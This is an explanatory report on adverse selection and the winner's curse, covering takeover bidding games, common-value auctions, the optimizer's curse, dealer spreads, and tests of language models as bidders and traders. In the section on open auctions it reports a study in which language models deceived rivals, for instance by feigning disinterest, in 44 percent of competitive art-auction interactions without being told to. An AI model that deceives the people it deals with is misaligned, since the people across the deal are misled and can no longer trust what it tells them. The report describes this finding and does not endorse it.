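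In the simplest version, the firm is equally likely to be bad, worth 30 to both its owner and the buyer, or good, worth 60 to its owner and 130 to the buyer. A bid between 30 and 60 buys only the bad firm and can't make a profit. A bid of 60 buys either firm, which is worth 80 to the buyer on average, for an average profit of 20. A buyer who cuts the bid to 50 because the firm might be bad is therefore making a mistake, since the owner will accept 50 only if the firm is bad.

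### What people bid

MBA students were the first to try the 50 percent version, according to Collins in *Bounded awareness*. They read a description of the two companies and named a price between 0 and 150 dollars per share. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) reports the results for two groups, 123 people with no money at stake and 66 with money at stake. Fewer than 10 percent of each group gave the correct answer, which was zero. Most bids were between 50 and 75 dollars. The group with money at stake bid somewhat less, but the results were otherwise similar.

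Thaler describes a typical bidder as reasoning that the firm is worth 50 on average to its owner and therefore 75 to the buyer, so a price in between should benefit both. That would be right if the owner also had to decide before learning the result of the exploration. But the owner decides after learning it, so a buyer who bids between 50 and 75 loses an average of between 12.50 and 18.75 per share when the owner accepts.

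The form of the question could account for some of the errors. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, point to a potential problem with a game in which the best choice is at the very end of the range and amounts to not taking part. Someone asked to name a bid might assume it must be above zero. But this can't easily explain why so many bids fall between 50 and 75, where the faulty calculation would put them.

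Other groups have made the same error as the American students. In a Korean book on decision-making, Min (2014) describes giving 240 business students at Sogang University in Seoul five minutes to answer the problem in 2009. Only 28 bid zero, while 119 bid between 50 and 75. *Same Process, Different Outcomes* (Casari, Zhang and Jackson, 2015) reviewed nine later experiments with the game and found that the error persisted in all of them.

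Samuelson and Bazerman noticed that because these mistakes lead buyers to bid too much, more sales go through than would between fully rational parties. Each sale transfers the firm to the side that can make more of it, which leaves the two sides together better off. But the buyer loses money, so the owner's profit is larger than the combined gain. An agent that bids this way is giving away its principal's money, even if the deals look productive.

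### When the seller names the price

Samuelson and Bazerman also ran the exercise with the owner making a single offer that the buyer could take or leave. Seeing a price before committing does not protect the buyer, because the owner of a nearly worthless firm can ask for 90 as easily as the owner of a good one. If buyers were willing to pay 90, every owner whose firm was worth less than that to them would ask for it, and buyers would pay 90 for firms worth 67.50 to them on average.

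More elaborate bargaining does not solve the problem. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) builds on work by Samuelson (1984) and Myerson (1985) to show that if the multiplier is below 2 and values start at zero, no voluntary bargaining procedure leads to any trade, whichever side makes the offers and however many rounds there are. An owner can always act as if the firm were better than it is, so any procedure has to leave owners at least as much profit as they could make by pretending. With a multiplier of 1.5, those profits would add up to at least twice the total gains from trade, and no buyer would willingly cover the difference. The result assumes that the buyer can't check the firm's value beforehand and that payment can't depend on its value once known, which is why inspections and warranties can help.

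When the worst possible firm has some value, the buyer can learn about a firm's value from the asking price. Suppose the firm is worth at least 20 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer, and that owners ask for exactly what the firm is worth to the buyer. The buyer then breaks even on every purchase, and so is equally willing to accept or refuse. If the buyer always accepts a price of 30 but accepts 60 only one time in eight, the owner of the worst firm does better asking for 30. That brings a sure profit of 10, while asking for 60 brings a profit of 40 one time in eight, or 5 on average. The owner of a firm worth 40 can't profit at 30, so he asks for 60 and takes the one chance in eight of selling. The buyer can believe high prices here only because he usually refuses them, which means that good firms seldom sell.

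When trade is possible, who names the price also affects who gets the gains. In the version with two possible values, a buyer who makes the offer pays 60 and keeps an average profit of 20. An owner who makes the offer can ask for up to 80, the price at which the buyer only breaks even. In the experiments, though, owners who set the price did not fully exploit what they knew. Samuelson and Bazerman concluded that people on both sides tended to act as if the other side had the same information they did.

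### When the buyer knows more

Sometimes the buyer is the better-informed party. *Smart Buyers* (Burkart and Lee, 2016) gives the examples of a publisher who can judge the market for a manuscript better than its author, and an experienced collector who wants a work by a new artist. In these cases the seller worries about being paid too little. Low offers are the most suspicious because the buyer might make one for something very valuable, whereas for an uninformed buyer high prices are the most dangerous.

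Reversing who knows the value changes the outcome of the takeover game. Suppose the firm is still worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50 percent more to the buyer, but only the buyer knows the result of the exploration. The owner names a price. An owner who reasons that the firm is worth 50 on average might ask for 60. The buyer accepts whenever the firm is worth at least 40 to the owner. Such firms are worth 70 to the owner on average, so the owner loses an average of 10 per sale.

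The owner can avoid the loss by asking for more. At a price of 75, the buyer accepts if the firm is worth at least 50 to the owner. Those firms are worth 75 to the owner on average, so the owner breaks even. The best price is 112.50. The buyer then accepts only when the firm is worth at least 75 to the owner, which happens a quarter of the time, and the owner makes an average of 25 per sale.

Trade is now possible with the same 50 percent gain that was too small before. When the owner knows the value, the worst firms are the most likely to remain on sale, and a 50 percent gain on them is worth little. The same percentage is worth much more when the buyer knows the value, because the best firms remain on sale. *Asymmetric solutions to asymmetric information problems* calls this a "market for gems" because the low-value goods disappear first.

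Trade can also break down completely when the buyer is fully informed and the seller is uninformed, as Kartik and Zhong (2019) note in *Lemonade from Lemons*. This would happen in the takeover game if the buyer could improve poor firms a great deal but excellent ones hardly at all. Suppose the buyer's gain were 30 percent of the gap between the firm's value to its owner and 100. A firm worth 90 to its owner would then be worth 93 to the buyer. If the owner asked for 93, the buyer would accept only for firms worth between 90 and 100 to the owner. Those firms would be worth 95 on average, so the owner would lose an average of 2 per sale. The owner would lose more at any lower price.

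## Winning an auction against other estimates

A buyer can overpay even when nobody knows more than the buyer does. Suppose several companies bid for drilling rights to the same stretch of seabed. Each has its own survey, and the surveys are equally accurate and correct on average. The company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most, so the winner is usually the one whose survey overestimated the value most. The *winner's curse* is the loss a bidder makes by ignoring that winning implies the other bidders estimated the value lower.

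### Oil leases

Three petroleum engineers at Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the engineers' job was to prevent a repeat. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) recounts their claim that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year. A company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* modeled this argument mathematically and found that it holds much more generally.

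*Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) credits the economist Robert Wilson with the first analysis, in 1969, of equilibrium bidding for a good with a common value. In an equilibrium, no bidder could do better by changing only their own strategy. With two bidders, each one's best guess of the good's value before the auction is their own estimate. The winner then learns that the other bidder's estimate was lower, so the good's expected value falls below the winner's own estimate. Wilson calculated how far below their estimates bidders should bid to allow for this.

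Kagel notes that many theorists use "winner's curse" to mean the fall in an item's expected value when a bidder learns they have won, even if bidders fully allow for it. As this report uses the term, a bidder who allows for that fall does not suffer the curse, and neither does a bidder whose value for the item is purely private.

### How far off the highest estimate is

Suppose the good is worth V to everyone, and each of n bidders receives a *signal*, an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent, and every error between −a and a is equally likely.

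The signals then fall at random in a range 2a wide, from V − a to V + a, and divide it into n + 1 gaps. All the gaps have the same average width, 2a/(n + 1). The highest signal is one gap below the top of the range, so its average error is

a − 2a/(n + 1) = a(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If a tract is worth 100 and a = 20, the averages for four signals, from lowest to highest, are 88, 96, 104 and 112, so the highest signal is 12 too high on average. With seven signals, the averages run from 85 to 115 in steps of 5, and the highest is 15 too high on average. The average of all the signals is 100 in both cases.

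A bidder who knew nothing about the value before seeing a signal of 112 should therefore expect the tract to be worth 100 after beating three rivals and 97 after beating six. A bidder who bid that much would only break even on average. The next table shows how the winner fares in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder pays their own bid, when everyone bids a fixed amount below their signal.

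| Bidders | Average error of the highest signal | Winner's average result if all bid 10 below their signals | Winner's average result if all bid 20 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | gains 3.3 | gains 13.3 |
| 4 | 12 | loses 2 | gains 8 |
| 7 | 15 | loses 5 | gains 5 |
| 20 | 18.1 | loses 8.1 | gains 1.9 |

A discount of 10 makes money against one rival and loses it against three.

More rivals also give bidders a reason to bid higher, because a bid with a wide profit margin becomes less likely to win. With private values, this is the only effect. A bidder who mistook the signal for a private value would bid 10 below it against three rivals but only 5.7 below it against six. With a common value, the two effects almost exactly cancel in this example, and the equilibrium bid stays about 20 below the signal however many rivals there are. The value can't be lower than that, so the winner can't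 lose money.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders therefore don't need to build in a profit margin, only the correction for winning. Because the price depends on the runner-up, bidders should bid what the good would be worth if the runner-up's signal were as high as their own. That bid is a(n − 2)/n below their signal, or 10 below with four bidders and about 14 below with seven.

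### Whether people allow for it

Many economists doubted that oil companies would keep making the same expensive mistake. Kagel mentions that the engineers might have claimed there was a winner's curse to persuade rivals to bid less. Records of lease sales did not settle whether companies were overbidding. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) found that winners lost money on average in auctions with seven or more bidders, which is consistent with the curse. But most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more.

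The evidence is clearer for tracts next to one that a company already holds. That company knows more about the ground than its rivals. In theory, the rivals should break even on average but lose money on the tracts where the neighbour made no bid. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hendricks and Porter found convincing evidence of this pattern in offshore leases. Winning is therefore bad news when a better-informed party has stayed out, but the bidders who lose money on these tracts aren't necessarily careless, since the theory assumes that they allow for this and make up their losses on other tracts.

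Laboratory experiments can help show whether auction winners overpay through carelessness or bad luck. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to MBA students in Boston, in groups of 4 to 26 bidders. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. However, a few very high bids strongly affected the results, and the students had no chance to learn from their losses.

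In auctions run by Kagel and Dan Levin, a computer drew the item's value from a known range and gave each bidder a signal within a known distance of that value. After each round, participants saw every bid and signal, the true value and the winner's profit. Anyone who used up their starting money had to leave.

In *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) studied beginners. Over the first nine auctions in 11 sessions, winners lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 41 percent of participants went bankrupt. The losses were widespread, since 82 percent of winning bids exceeded the expected value for someone with the highest signal. After the worst bidders went bankrupt and the rest gained experience, winners made money on average, though far less than they could have.

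Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, recruited people who had already been in at least one common-value auction experiment. In groups of three or four, winners made $4.32 on average, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54 on average, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.82. The same people had learned to bid profitably in small groups, but they bid higher when they had more rivals. Kagel concludes that they had learned what worked in a particular setting without understanding the principle behind it.

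Announcing the lowest signal produced more evidence of the same error. Careful bidders should raise their bids after the announcement, because they have already assumed that the other signals are low, and the lowest is on average higher than they assumed. In the large groups, however, the announcement lowered the seller's revenue by an average of $1.79, when theory predicted an increase of $1.78. It probably led the most optimistic bidders, who had not allowed for low signals at all, to lower their bids.

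Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that reckless bids could be rational for people who could not lose more than their starting money. But nearly all participants had enough money to make such bids unprofitable. Also, if the objection were right, the boldest bidding would have been in the small groups, but it wasn't. Kagel credits Holt and Sherman (1994) with an experiment that rules out another possible motive, the thrill of winning. Professional experience didn't prevent the curse. In an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), bidders from the construction industry competed to offer the lowest price for a job, and the winners were often those who had most underestimated its cost.

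A bidder can suffer the winner's curse even with a low signal. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a second-price auction that Avery and Kagel (1997) tested, in which the prize is worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4. Each of two bidders sees one of the numbers. A bidder who ignores what winning implies bids the number they saw plus 2.5, the average value of the unseen number. If both do this, a winner who saw a 2 pays the other number plus 2.5 for a prize worth the other number plus 2, and loses 0.5 every time. Inexperienced participants were more likely to bid this way.

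### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five language models in seven kinds of auction. In the common-value auctions, the prize was worth between 20 and 29 dollars, and each bidder received a signal up to 20 dollars above or below the prize's value. Every bidder in an auction used the same model, with instructions to maximize expected profit. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o by group size.

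| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Wins that made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

Shah and colleagues attribute these losses to the winner's curse, and the losses do grow with the number of rivals. But most of the loss probably came from a simpler mistake: many bidders bid more than the prize could possibly be worth. The prize was worth 24.50 on average, so an average loss of 5.55 implies winning bids of about 30, and no prize was worth more than 29. This explanation assumes that the first-price bidders were told the range of values and the range of errors, as the second-price bidders were. The paper prints the common-value instructions only for the second-price version.

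A bidder who knows that the value is between 20 and 29 learns nothing more from a signal of 36, because that signal is equally likely at every value in the range. The bidder should therefore expect a value of 24.50. The same is true of any signal from 9 to 40, which covers more than three quarters of signals. Winning with a signal of 36 lowers the expected value to about 23.90 with four bidders and 23.30 with seven. At that signal, ignoring what winning implies causes an error of about 1, compared with 11.50 for ignoring the range and taking the signal as the value.

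A bidder who used the range correctly but ignored what winning implies, and so bid the full expected value, would lose only about 0.60 per win with four bidders and 0.90 with seven. GPT-4o lost several times as much. Its losses are closer to those of a bidder who ignores the range and always bids 9 below the signal, which would average 3.00, 4.33, 5.29 and 6.00 for the four group sizes, though other rules might fit as well. Whatever rule it followed, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model understands what winning implies, because a larger error makes that hard to detect. Kagel and Levin's design was a better test because they drew values from a range much wider than the errors and computed for each participant the lowest and highest values consistent with the signal.

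GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly in first-price auctions with private values, deviating from the equilibrium by an average of 0.08 percent. With a common value, its deviation was 30 percent, compared with 54 to 60 percent for the other four models and 48 percent for people. Shah and colleagues measure common-value deviations by profit, so the 30 percent is not on the same scale as the 0.08, and it comes from only 30 bids. Their equilibrium formula for common values also applies only to signals well inside the range of possible values, and no signal can meet that condition when the errors are wider than the range. Still, the contrast suggests that GPT-5-mini bid much better when it was told what the prize was worth than when it had to estimate the value.

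This fits a finding about much smaller models. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave six open reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, using data from eBay and a simulated advertising market. With enough room to finish reasoning, five of them achieved 91 to 100 percent of the advantage that an exact calculator had over a model that did no reasoning. Small models can evidently balance a bigger margin against a better chance of winning when someone else supplies the estimates. The test did not require them to revise their estimate of value in light of winning, as bidders must in a common-value auction.

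The five models that Shah and colleagues tested are all old by the standards of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the newest model, GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also ran auctions with language models as bidders, but only with private values. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare models with people, cites Shah and colleagues' GPT-4 results for common-value auctions. No published experiment appears to test the current leading models on the winner's curse.

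*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, gives some independent support. It ran common-value auctions in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek models competed against programs that stood in for human bidders. Both models bid somewhat below their estimates, but when those estimates were high, they still bid too much and suffered the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they barely adjusted for having probably underestimated the value. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the losses. Shah and colleagues had found no improvement over 15 rounds with GPT-4o, but they tested learning only in auctions without a common value.

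The ICLR study also found that the equilibrium bid may no longer be the best choice against language models that bid aggressively, possibly because beating an aggressive bidder suggests a larger overestimate than beating a careful one. If rivals bid only 5 below their signals, a bidder who bids 20 below wins only when their own signal is at least 15 higher than all the others, and a signal that far above the rest is probably much too high.

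In an open auction, bidders can also learn from how their rivals behave, but rivals may mislead them. *Do Language Models Deceive?* found deceptive behaviour in 44 percent of competitive interactions in art auctions between language models, although nobody had told the models to deceive. The models said their tactics included pretending not to be interested, which would easily have fooled an agent that lowered its valuation because others seemed unimpressed. The models also gave very low values to masterpieces without a record of past ownership, even when they recognized the picture. That may have been sensible, since most paintings that look like a famous work are copies.

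### Choosing the best of many estimates

An error like the winner's curse can arise even without rivals or a better-informed seller. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate from several uncertain ones is likely to pick one they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it can expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten such options the expected disappointment is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

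Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. An option that is much better than the rest will usually come first whatever the errors in the estimates, so we can infer less about its error from its coming first.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust the estimates with Bayes' rule before comparing them. In the simplest case, this means moving each estimate toward the average of all the options:

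adjusted estimate = average + h × (estimate − average)

Here h is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose an agent compares second-hand laptops whose true values have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, and the errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation. Then h is one half, and a laptop that looks 200 dollars better than average is probably only 100 dollars better. If the agent is equally unsure about every laptop, the adjustment doesn't change which one it picks, but it lowers the most it should pay. If the agent is less sure about some laptops, it should move its estimates for those further toward the average, which may change which one it picks.

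AI developers face the same problem when they measure their systems. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that the top score on a leaderboard of language models tends to overstate how good the winning model is, because the score comes from a limited set of tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that test changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. Judging a change by that measurement alone is the same mistake as valuing a car without considering why its owner agreed to sell. If a change makes a system 1 point worse, and the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the test will show an improvement about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the measurement is 1.53 points too high on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

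Testing the chosen option again on new data does not always protect against the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average, trained on data from a randomized experiment and checked on separate data, yet none of the benefit it predicts for the chosen option is real. The search for the best option leads to a region with little data, where the model is badly wrong even though it is accurate elsewhere.

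A shopping agent that searches thousands of listings for the largest gap between its own valuation and the asking price would face the winner's curse even if sellers set their prices at random. A car it picks may be fairly priced and look cheap only because the agent has overvalued it.

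## Setting a price when some traders know more

A shopping agent can ignore any listing it doubts, but a *market maker*, a dealer who stands ready to buy from or sell to anyone, has to trade even with people who know more. Market makers stay in business by buying at one price, the *bid*, and selling at a higher one, the *ask*. The gap between the two is the *spread*. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes Treynor's observation that with a wider spread, a dealer loses less to informed traders and earns more from everyone else.

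Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a dealer who has no running costs, doesn't mind risk and faces enough competition to make no profit on average. The dealer still sets a spread between the buying and selling prices, purely because some customers know more.

### The break-even prices

In the simplest case, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. A share m of them know the value, so they buy if it is 1 and sell if it is 0. The rest buy or sell at random, and the dealer can't tell which traders know the value.

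If the value is 1, all the informed traders and half the others buy, so the chance that the next trader buys is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If the value is 0, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − m)/2. Averaged over both cases, the chance of a purchase is 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

P(value is 1 | purchase) = [(1 + m)/2 × 1/2] / (1/2) = (1 + m)/2

This is also the asset's expected value after a purchase, so it is the dealer's break-even ask. By the same reasoning, the break-even bid is (1 − m)/2, and the spread is m.

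The dealer sets both the buying and the selling price to account for what a customer's acceptance would reveal about the asset's value, so the dealer has no reason to regret the trade whether the next customer buys or sells.

Suppose 20 of every 100 traders are informed, and the dealer buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60. Each informed trader makes 0.40, so the dealer loses 8 to them in total. Each of the 80 uninformed traders loses 0.10 on average, so the dealer recovers the 8 from them. A dealer who both bought and sold at 0.50, the asset's average value, would lose 10 to the informed traders and earn nothing from the others.

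For other values, the spread is m times the gap between the high value and the low one. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) gives this formula as the textbook result. If a car is equally likely to be worth 4,000 or 10,000 and a fifth of traders know which, the dealer should buy at 6,400 and sell at 7,600.

### What the dealer learns from each trade

After one purchase, the dealer in the 20 percent case puts the chance that the asset is worth 1 at 0.60. The new bid is 0.50, because a sale would cancel out what the purchase revealed, and the new ask is 0.69. After a second purchase, the chance is 0.69, the bid is 0.60 and the ask is 0.77. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + m)/(1 − m), which is 1.5 here, and each sale divides them by the same number. Two purchases in a row therefore raise the chance from one half to (1 + m)² / [2(1 + m²)].

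| Share who know the value | Bid | Ask | Chance that the value is 1 after two purchases | Informed trader's profit | Uninformed trader's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

As m, the share of informed traders, approaches 1, the bid falls toward 0 and the ask rises toward 1. A single trade then reveals almost everything, and informed traders make almost nothing because they pay nearly 1 for something worth 1. If everyone is informed, nobody is left to lose money, so nobody can profit from trading, as the no-trade theorem predicts.

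More informed traders make the spread wider at first, but they also bring it down sooner. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that doubling the share of informed traders from 10 to 20 percent roughly doubles the spread for any given dealer beliefs, while prices absorb nearly all the private information in about a quarter of the time. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) found that in a simulated market where dealers learned to price by trial and error, informed orders hurt dealers most when few traders were informed, because the dealers took the losses without learning much about the value.

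So far the uninformed traders have bought and sold at any price, which real customers won't do. In another of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, a share is worth 1 or 11, and uninformed traders value it at anything from nothing to twice its average value, depending on their needs. Suppose the chance of 11 is one in five, so the average is 3, and 30 of every 100 traders are informed. At an ask of 4.50, a quarter of the 70 uninformed traders buy, and the dealer makes about 26 from them. If the share is worth 11, the 30 informed traders also buy and cost the dealer 195. Since that happens one time in five, the average loss to them is 39, which is more than the dealer makes from the uninformed. A higher ask drives away more uninformed buyers, until none are left at 6. A lower ask earns less from the uninformed and loses more to the informed. The dealer can't break even at any ask that attracts uninformed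 buyers, so it stops selling.

Once both sides of a market close in this way, it tends to stay closed, because without trades, prices can't come to reflect the private information that made trading too risky. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone might do better if the dealer didn't have to break even on every trade, but could lose money on some to gain that information and recover the losses on later ones.

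### Large orders and the cost of information

In the simplest case every order is for one unit, so only its direction matters. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) studies what a dealer can learn from order size. One insider knows the asset's value, other people buy and sell random amounts, and the dealer sees only the net total before setting a price. Suppose the asset is worth $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and the random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 units. In equilibrium, the dealer raises the price by half a cent for each unit of net buying. An insider who knows that the value is $110 buys 1,000 units, which pushes the price to $105 on average and earns an expected $5,000. Buying 2,000 units would push the price to $110 on average and earn nothing. The insider therefore holds back, and the price reveals only half of the private information,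 measured by the reduction in the variance of the value. Doubling the standard deviation of the random orders would let the insider trade and earn twice as much, because the insider's order would be harder to detect. A dealer who offers any quantity at the price for one unit loses the protection of a price that rises with order size.

Prices can't reveal everything if information costs money to collect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if they did, anyone could learn the facts for free from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But then the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by starting research. In their model, other influences also move prices, so prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and people take up research until its profits just cover its cost. In the 0-or-1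 market, if learning the value costs 0.30 per trade, traders have a reason to become informed until m reaches 0.4, where an informed trade earns exactly 0.30. Each uninformed trader then loses 0.20 on average. With 40 informed traders and 60 uninformed ones, the uninformed traders lose 12 in total, which covers the whole cost of the research.

*Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes the people who keep trading on those terms as agents whose existence is a theoretical hypothesis. Glosten and Milgrom suppose that they have ordinary needs, such as raising cash after losing a job or investing after a promotion. Data from Kalshi, an American exchange for prediction-market contracts, suggest that error also plays a large part. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analyses 41.6 million trades there and finds that informed trading moved prices more in "single-name"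 markets, which concern a particular person or company, than in markets about broad outcomes. Yet spreads in the single-name markets were only modestly wider, and market makers earned twice as much per contract, because other traders bet too heavily on "yes". According to *Study's Finding* (Edelstein, 2026), they bought "yes" about 61 percent of the time in these markets, where it won about 32 percent of the time. Market makers can therefore still do well in a market with many informed traders if enough of their other customers overpay.

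### When an agent's prices go out of date

Glosten and Milgrom's dealer can change both prices after every trade, but an AI agent that lists goods at fixed prices may not review those prices for days. If the dealer in the 20 percent case left the ask at 0.60 after two purchases, a third buyer would pay 0.60 for something worth 0.77 on average.

Standing prices also become outdated when nobody trades, because the value of the goods changes. Suppose an agent lists 100 graphics cards at 500 dollars each, the going rate, and leaves them for a week. By then 20 are worth 600 dollars, 20 are worth 400 and 60 are still worth 500. Bargain hunters buy all 20 underpriced cards. Nobody buys the overpriced ones, and ordinary customers buy six of the rest. The 26 cards sold are worth 577 dollars on average, although the original prices were right and the changes in value averaged out to zero.

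The bargain hunters in this example don't need private information if they can read public prices sooner than the agent does. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the same problem on stock exchanges, where public news can make every dealer's prices outdated at once and the fastest trader can "snipe" them. Studies of message records from the London Stock Exchange found that races to do this are frequent, last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading.

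One remedy is to collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and execute them together at a single price, so that being slightly faster brings no advantage. The drawback is that prices can't react to news between rounds. When Taiwan's exchange switched from this system to continuous trading in 2020, share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more accurate and the shares became easier to trade. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

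A language model that takes seconds or minutes to decide will probably be one of the slower traders in such a race. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that agents trading large American shares chose the right kind of news to act on but acted too late to profit from it. An agent that is too slow to exploit other people's outdated prices will probably also be too slow to correct its own. It can limit its losses by setting its offers to expire quickly, offering small quantities and withdrawing its prices before scheduled news.

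The agent can also measure how much it is losing this way. Professional dealers compare the price of each trade with the market price a little later and call the difference a *markout*. If an agent sells at 500 and the market price soon afterward is 520, the markout is −20. One negative markout may be bad luck, but a negative average suggests that the agent attracts buyers mainly when its price is too low. In simulations, *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a simple dealing program quoting the best price in the market generally had worse markouts when it offered 20 units than when it offered 2.

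Answering every request for a quote carries a similar risk, even if each price is up to date. A counterpart can ask for prices on fifty used phones and buy only the three that the agent has undervalued. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, add that a dealer's prices may reveal whether the dealer is eager to buy or to sell, which clients can exploit. Many financial dealers already answer such requests automatically. *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) models one way to protect them: adding a margin for clients who are likely to be informed. In its model of bond trading, these clients are more likely than others to accept a given spread, so it may be worth checking a client who accepts unusually often.

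An agent sometimes does better by refusing to trade than by naming any price. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) compared simulated dealers that always had to quote with dealers that could occasionally decline to quote, offer only to buy, or offer only to sell. The dealers with this freedom earned higher returns, or higher returns relative to the risk they took.

### Language models in real and simulated markets

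Most tests of language models as traders have them accept prices that others set. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. On Polymarket, another prediction market, the same models lost an average of 1.1 percent over four weeks, though one made no trades.

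These losses don't measure how much the models lost to better-informed traders, because wrong forecasts, fees and the spread would also have cost them money. According to Zhang and colleagues, the spread is often 2 to 5 cents on a contract that pays a dollar. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 has lost 4 percent, even if its forecast was perfect. The spread may partly compensate market makers for their losses to informed traders, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, so an uninformed trader can bear some of those losses without trading with an informed one.

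In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver describes a more specific weakness. The models it examined were reasonably good at recognizing informed counterparties and could explain how to adjust their prices, but they sometimes still traded with those counterparties at prices that implied an expected loss. This observation is qualitative and doesn't establish how often the models made the mistake. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well language models set buying and selling prices for a known mix of informed and uninformed traders, although the 0-or-1 market would provide an exact answer to compare their prices with.

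The evidence is better that models can exploit a dealer who prices badly. In a simulation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two Claude models and a Gemini model took turns as traders who could see an asset's true value. The dealer quoted a fixed spread of 0.5 percent around a reference price. The models detected when that price was wrong and traded in the right direction, which moved it closer to the true value. A fixed spread protects a dealer from such traders only while the reference price is off by less than half that spread.

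## How to update on an offer and decide

A market maker can recover from one customer what it loses to another, but an agent with a single offer in front of it has to judge that offer. It can do so in five steps, the first three of which apply Bayes' rule:

1. List the kinds of counterpart who might have sent the offer, such as people who need to sell, people hiding a defect and outright frauds.
2. Estimate what share of all counterparts each kind makes up, and how often each would send this offer to this agent.
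3. Multiply the two figures for each kind and divide each result by their total. This gives the probability of each kind, given the offer.
4. Work out what the principal would gain or lose by accepting from each kind, and average those results using the probabilities.
5. Compare that average with declining, asking for different terms or paying for a check.

### Counting offers instead of sellers

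An agent can easily go wrong at the second step by counting sellers instead of the offers it receives. Suppose 2 percent of the sellers in a marketplace are frauds, who take the money and send nothing. The item costs 100 dollars and is worth 120 to the principal, so an honest deal gains 20 and a fraudulent one loses 100. Each fraud contacts 50 times as many buyers as an honest seller does.

| Kind | Sellers | Offers from each | Offers sent | Share of offers | Result of accepting |
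|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98 | 1 | 98 | 49.5% | gains 20 |
| Fraud | 2 | 50 | 100 | 50.5% | loses 100 |

An agent that puts the chance of fraud at 2 percent expects to gain an average of 17.60 by accepting, but it actually loses an average of 40.60.

If q is the chance of fraud, accepting pays only when

(1 − q) × 20 > q × 100

which means that q must be below 20/120, or one in six.

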